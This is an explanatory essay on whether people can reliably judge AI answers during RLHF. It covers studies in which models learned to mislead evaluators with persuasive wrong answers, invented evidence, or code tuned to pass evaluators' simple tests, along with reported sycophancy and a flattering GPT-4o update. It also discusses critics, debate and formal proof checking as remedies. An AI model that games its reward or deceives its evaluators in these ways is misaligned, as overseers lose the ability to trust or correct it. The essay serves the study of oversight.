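The comparisons used to train a reward model come from people, so RLHF can teach a skill its raters lack only if they recognise the skill when they see it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people can "recognize" good behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. In their best-known example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. It is unclear how to write a reward for a backflip by hand, so the researchers compared 900 pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip, which took less than an hour.

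Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made the idea an explicit assumption, writing that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". By "easier" they meant less labour, less effort or fewer insights, though they also allowed a reading in terms of complexity theory. They gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, because someone who can tell whether "yes" is right already knows the answer. They expected evaluation to be easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

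RLHF can rely on the assumption only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, can do so at a cost developers can afford, and can still do so after training has pushed the model towards whatever they approve of. The backflip meets all three requirements because a short clip shows everything that matters, but longer and more technical answers may not meet them.

### Judgement before and after RLHF

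*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run the programs on their own tests.

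For the stories, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models, a specialised one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one based on public votes between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests. The table gives percentages before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong: before | After | Wrong answers accepted: before | After |
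|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models' accuracy barely changed. People judging the stories were not much better than chance, which is a 50% error rate, even before RLHF, and were worse than chance after RLHF with the specialised reward model. Every choice came with an explanation, which Leike and colleagues had expected to help. After RLHF, the explanations for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become careless.

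The story results are weaker evidence than they look. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the training code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models did not receive the story. Because the policy could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not detect it, the policy could raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

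They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. This reverses the original result, but only in one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the evaluation with people. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original pattern.

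In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that popular training software often truncates text, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. People do face that limit in some real tasks, but the paper by Wen and colleagues mentioned neither choice and presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF.

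The programming result holds up better, although the experiment's code also shortened about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The policy was rewarded for passing two simple tests, and evaluators also relied on simple tests, so a policy that learned to get wrong programs past the first check was likely to get them past the second. In the cases Wen and colleagues examined, wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator had written. When they trained on true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

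Other work supports this finding but does not repeat the experiment. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, and on one benchmark it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes two related cases. Sharma and colleagues found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model was excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback from ordinary users has produced misleading systems, but they doubt that the same has been shown for feedback from paid raters.

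### The cost of checking

People can judge the stories well if they have enough time. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment came from groups of three to five readers who worked without a time limit. But RLHF needs many judgements, and the contractors who judged Christiano and colleagues' other tasks took only 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. The 92,900 comparisons in Swamy and colleagues' main experiment would take about 100 hours at four seconds each, but about 15,500 hours, or almost eight years of full-time work, at ten minutes each.

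Long proofs are even harder for people to judge. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said of training models on olympiad problems, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI reported that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six olympiad problems. Three former medallists graded the final test, but OpenAI did not disclose how it had scored proofs during training.

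Software companies show what can happen when work becomes easier to produce but not to check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review) per active developer was 2.09 times its early 2025 level. After removing company-wide effects, they estimated that AI had increased the number by a factor of 1.46.

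The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Review by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human work increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 210, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 100. The median length of a change also grew, from 35 to 61 lines.

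Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is weak evidence that the lost review did not matter, because someone has to notice a defect before undoing the change that caused it. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limits on its use, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

It is less clear whether each AI-written change is harder to review. He and colleagues found that such changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than others of the same size, but did not go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people write with AI in open-source projects close without explicit review.

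Reviewing a change may still take a person less time than writing it would. But once a model does the writing, how much gets checked depends instead on the human attention available for each answer, which has fallen.

### Machine-written critiques

One response is to train a model to point out flaws, so that the rater only has to confirm them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train such critics at OpenAI. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". Most of the tasks in that data did not involve code.

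The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic flags 16 of those 20 and 16 of the correct ones. The rater has 32 specific claims to check instead of 100 whole programs. But half the claims are false, and a rater who trusts the critic will reject 16 correct programs. The critic also misses the other four programs with bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

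Figures from He and colleagues for 2025 and 2026 show that automated review has since become routine. At the company they studied, it partly replaced human review, whereas McAleese and colleagues had designed their critics to assist human reviewers. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such automated reviewers.

### Debate and interactive proofs

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. Because each model is defending a different answer, it has more reason to find real flaws in the other's.

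Suppose one model gives a sum for a million numbers and a second model disputes it. The judge asks the first model for the sums of the two halves, which must add up to its total. If the total is wrong, the sum of at least one half is wrong too, and the second model picks that half. They divide it in the same way, and after 20 rounds only one number is left, which the judge can look up. The judge has done 20 additions and read one number instead of a million.

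The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little time questions a prover with unlimited computing power, often choosing the questions at random. Questioning lets the verifier check answers to more problems than written certificates are known to allow. For example, a prover can convince a verifier that any tautology is true by answering a short series of questions, with a negligible chance of error. A polynomial-time verifier can in this way check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that most theorists believe is larger than NP. Debate between two perfect players covers the same class.

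The theorem holds only if the opponent can always find the wrong half, and real debaters sometimes can't. If the opponent knows that the total is wrong but not which half contains the error, the judge learns nothing. Many disputes also lack a rule like addition that connects the whole to its parts. Two models that disagree about whether an economic policy would work may never reach a claim that the judge can look up.

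In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on the same collection of stories that Wen and colleagues used, and reported that it helped judges who could not read the whole story reach the right answer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a single model argued for its own choice without an opponent. The contrast suggests that an opponent helps, but the experiments also differed in other ways. As Chandna and colleagues point out, Khan and colleagues' judges had several aids for checking an argument and no time limit.

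### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a program rather than a person can check whether a proof is valid. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

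Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The others still need human readers, and OpenAI warned that some could contain errors. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually take months or years to review major results. A proof produced in a few hours of computation can therefore take people far longer to check.

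Even a proof that Lean accepts establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A correct formal version is "for every N there is a p such that p > N and both p and p + 2 are prime". If someone instead writes "for every N there is a p such that if p > N, then both p and p + 2 are prime", the statement is trivially true, because p = 0 is never greater than N and therefore satisfies it. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this statement, but that proof would not settle the conjecture.

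A reader can catch this mistake without reading the proof, so formal proof greatly helps human judges. They have to check only the statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. For the twin prime conjecture, that means one line and the definition of a prime. The Hodge conjecture for certain abelian varieties, which is also in OpenAI's collection, requires much more checking because its statement rests on many layers of definitions. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, it wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. Arkolith notes in *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* that experts outside the company still have to confirm that the code matches the informal mathematics.

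Lean also cannot check whether a result is new or important, or how the model found it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who regards claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists argue that people can judge difficult answers with help from AI models. Leike and colleagues proposed training a first model on tasks that people can judge, then using it to help them judge the next model's answers, and so on. To assess a long report, for example, a person could have one assistant check the calculations and another check the sources. At each step, the method requires only that judging an answer with help be easier than producing one.

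Sceptics reply that each model learns the mistakes in the judgements used to train it. If every step preserved 95% of the previous step's accuracy, about 60% of the original accuracy would remain after ten steps. Accuracy need not fall this way, because a helper model may also correct errors that people would have missed, as the critic models of McAleese and colleagues did. But the corrections may not outnumber the new mistakes, and models that miss the same errors will not correct each other.

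Optimists can also cite Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, in which answering correctly was a good way to earn reward once both models had the full story.

Sceptics reply that the flawed original is a better model of the future because the truncated stories, though a poor imitation of RLHF as developers practise it in 2026, fairly imitate RLHF on problems that nobody can check. When a question is too hard for both the policy and its judges, the policy cannot raise its reward by being right, but it can still become more persuasive. This is a reasonable argument about what training would reward, but the experiment cannot show how often developers will train on such problems without noticing.

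Sceptics also argue that people rarely discover their own failures of judgement. If a wrong answer fools every reviewer, it is recorded as right, so a shortage of known failures is weak evidence that judges are reliable. The best reply is to test judges on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not, as Wen and colleagues did, or to plant errors and count how many the judges find. Such tests can measure how much critics and debate help, and whether that help persists through training. But they require someone who knows the answer, so for problems beyond every expert, researchers can only extrapolate from easier ones.
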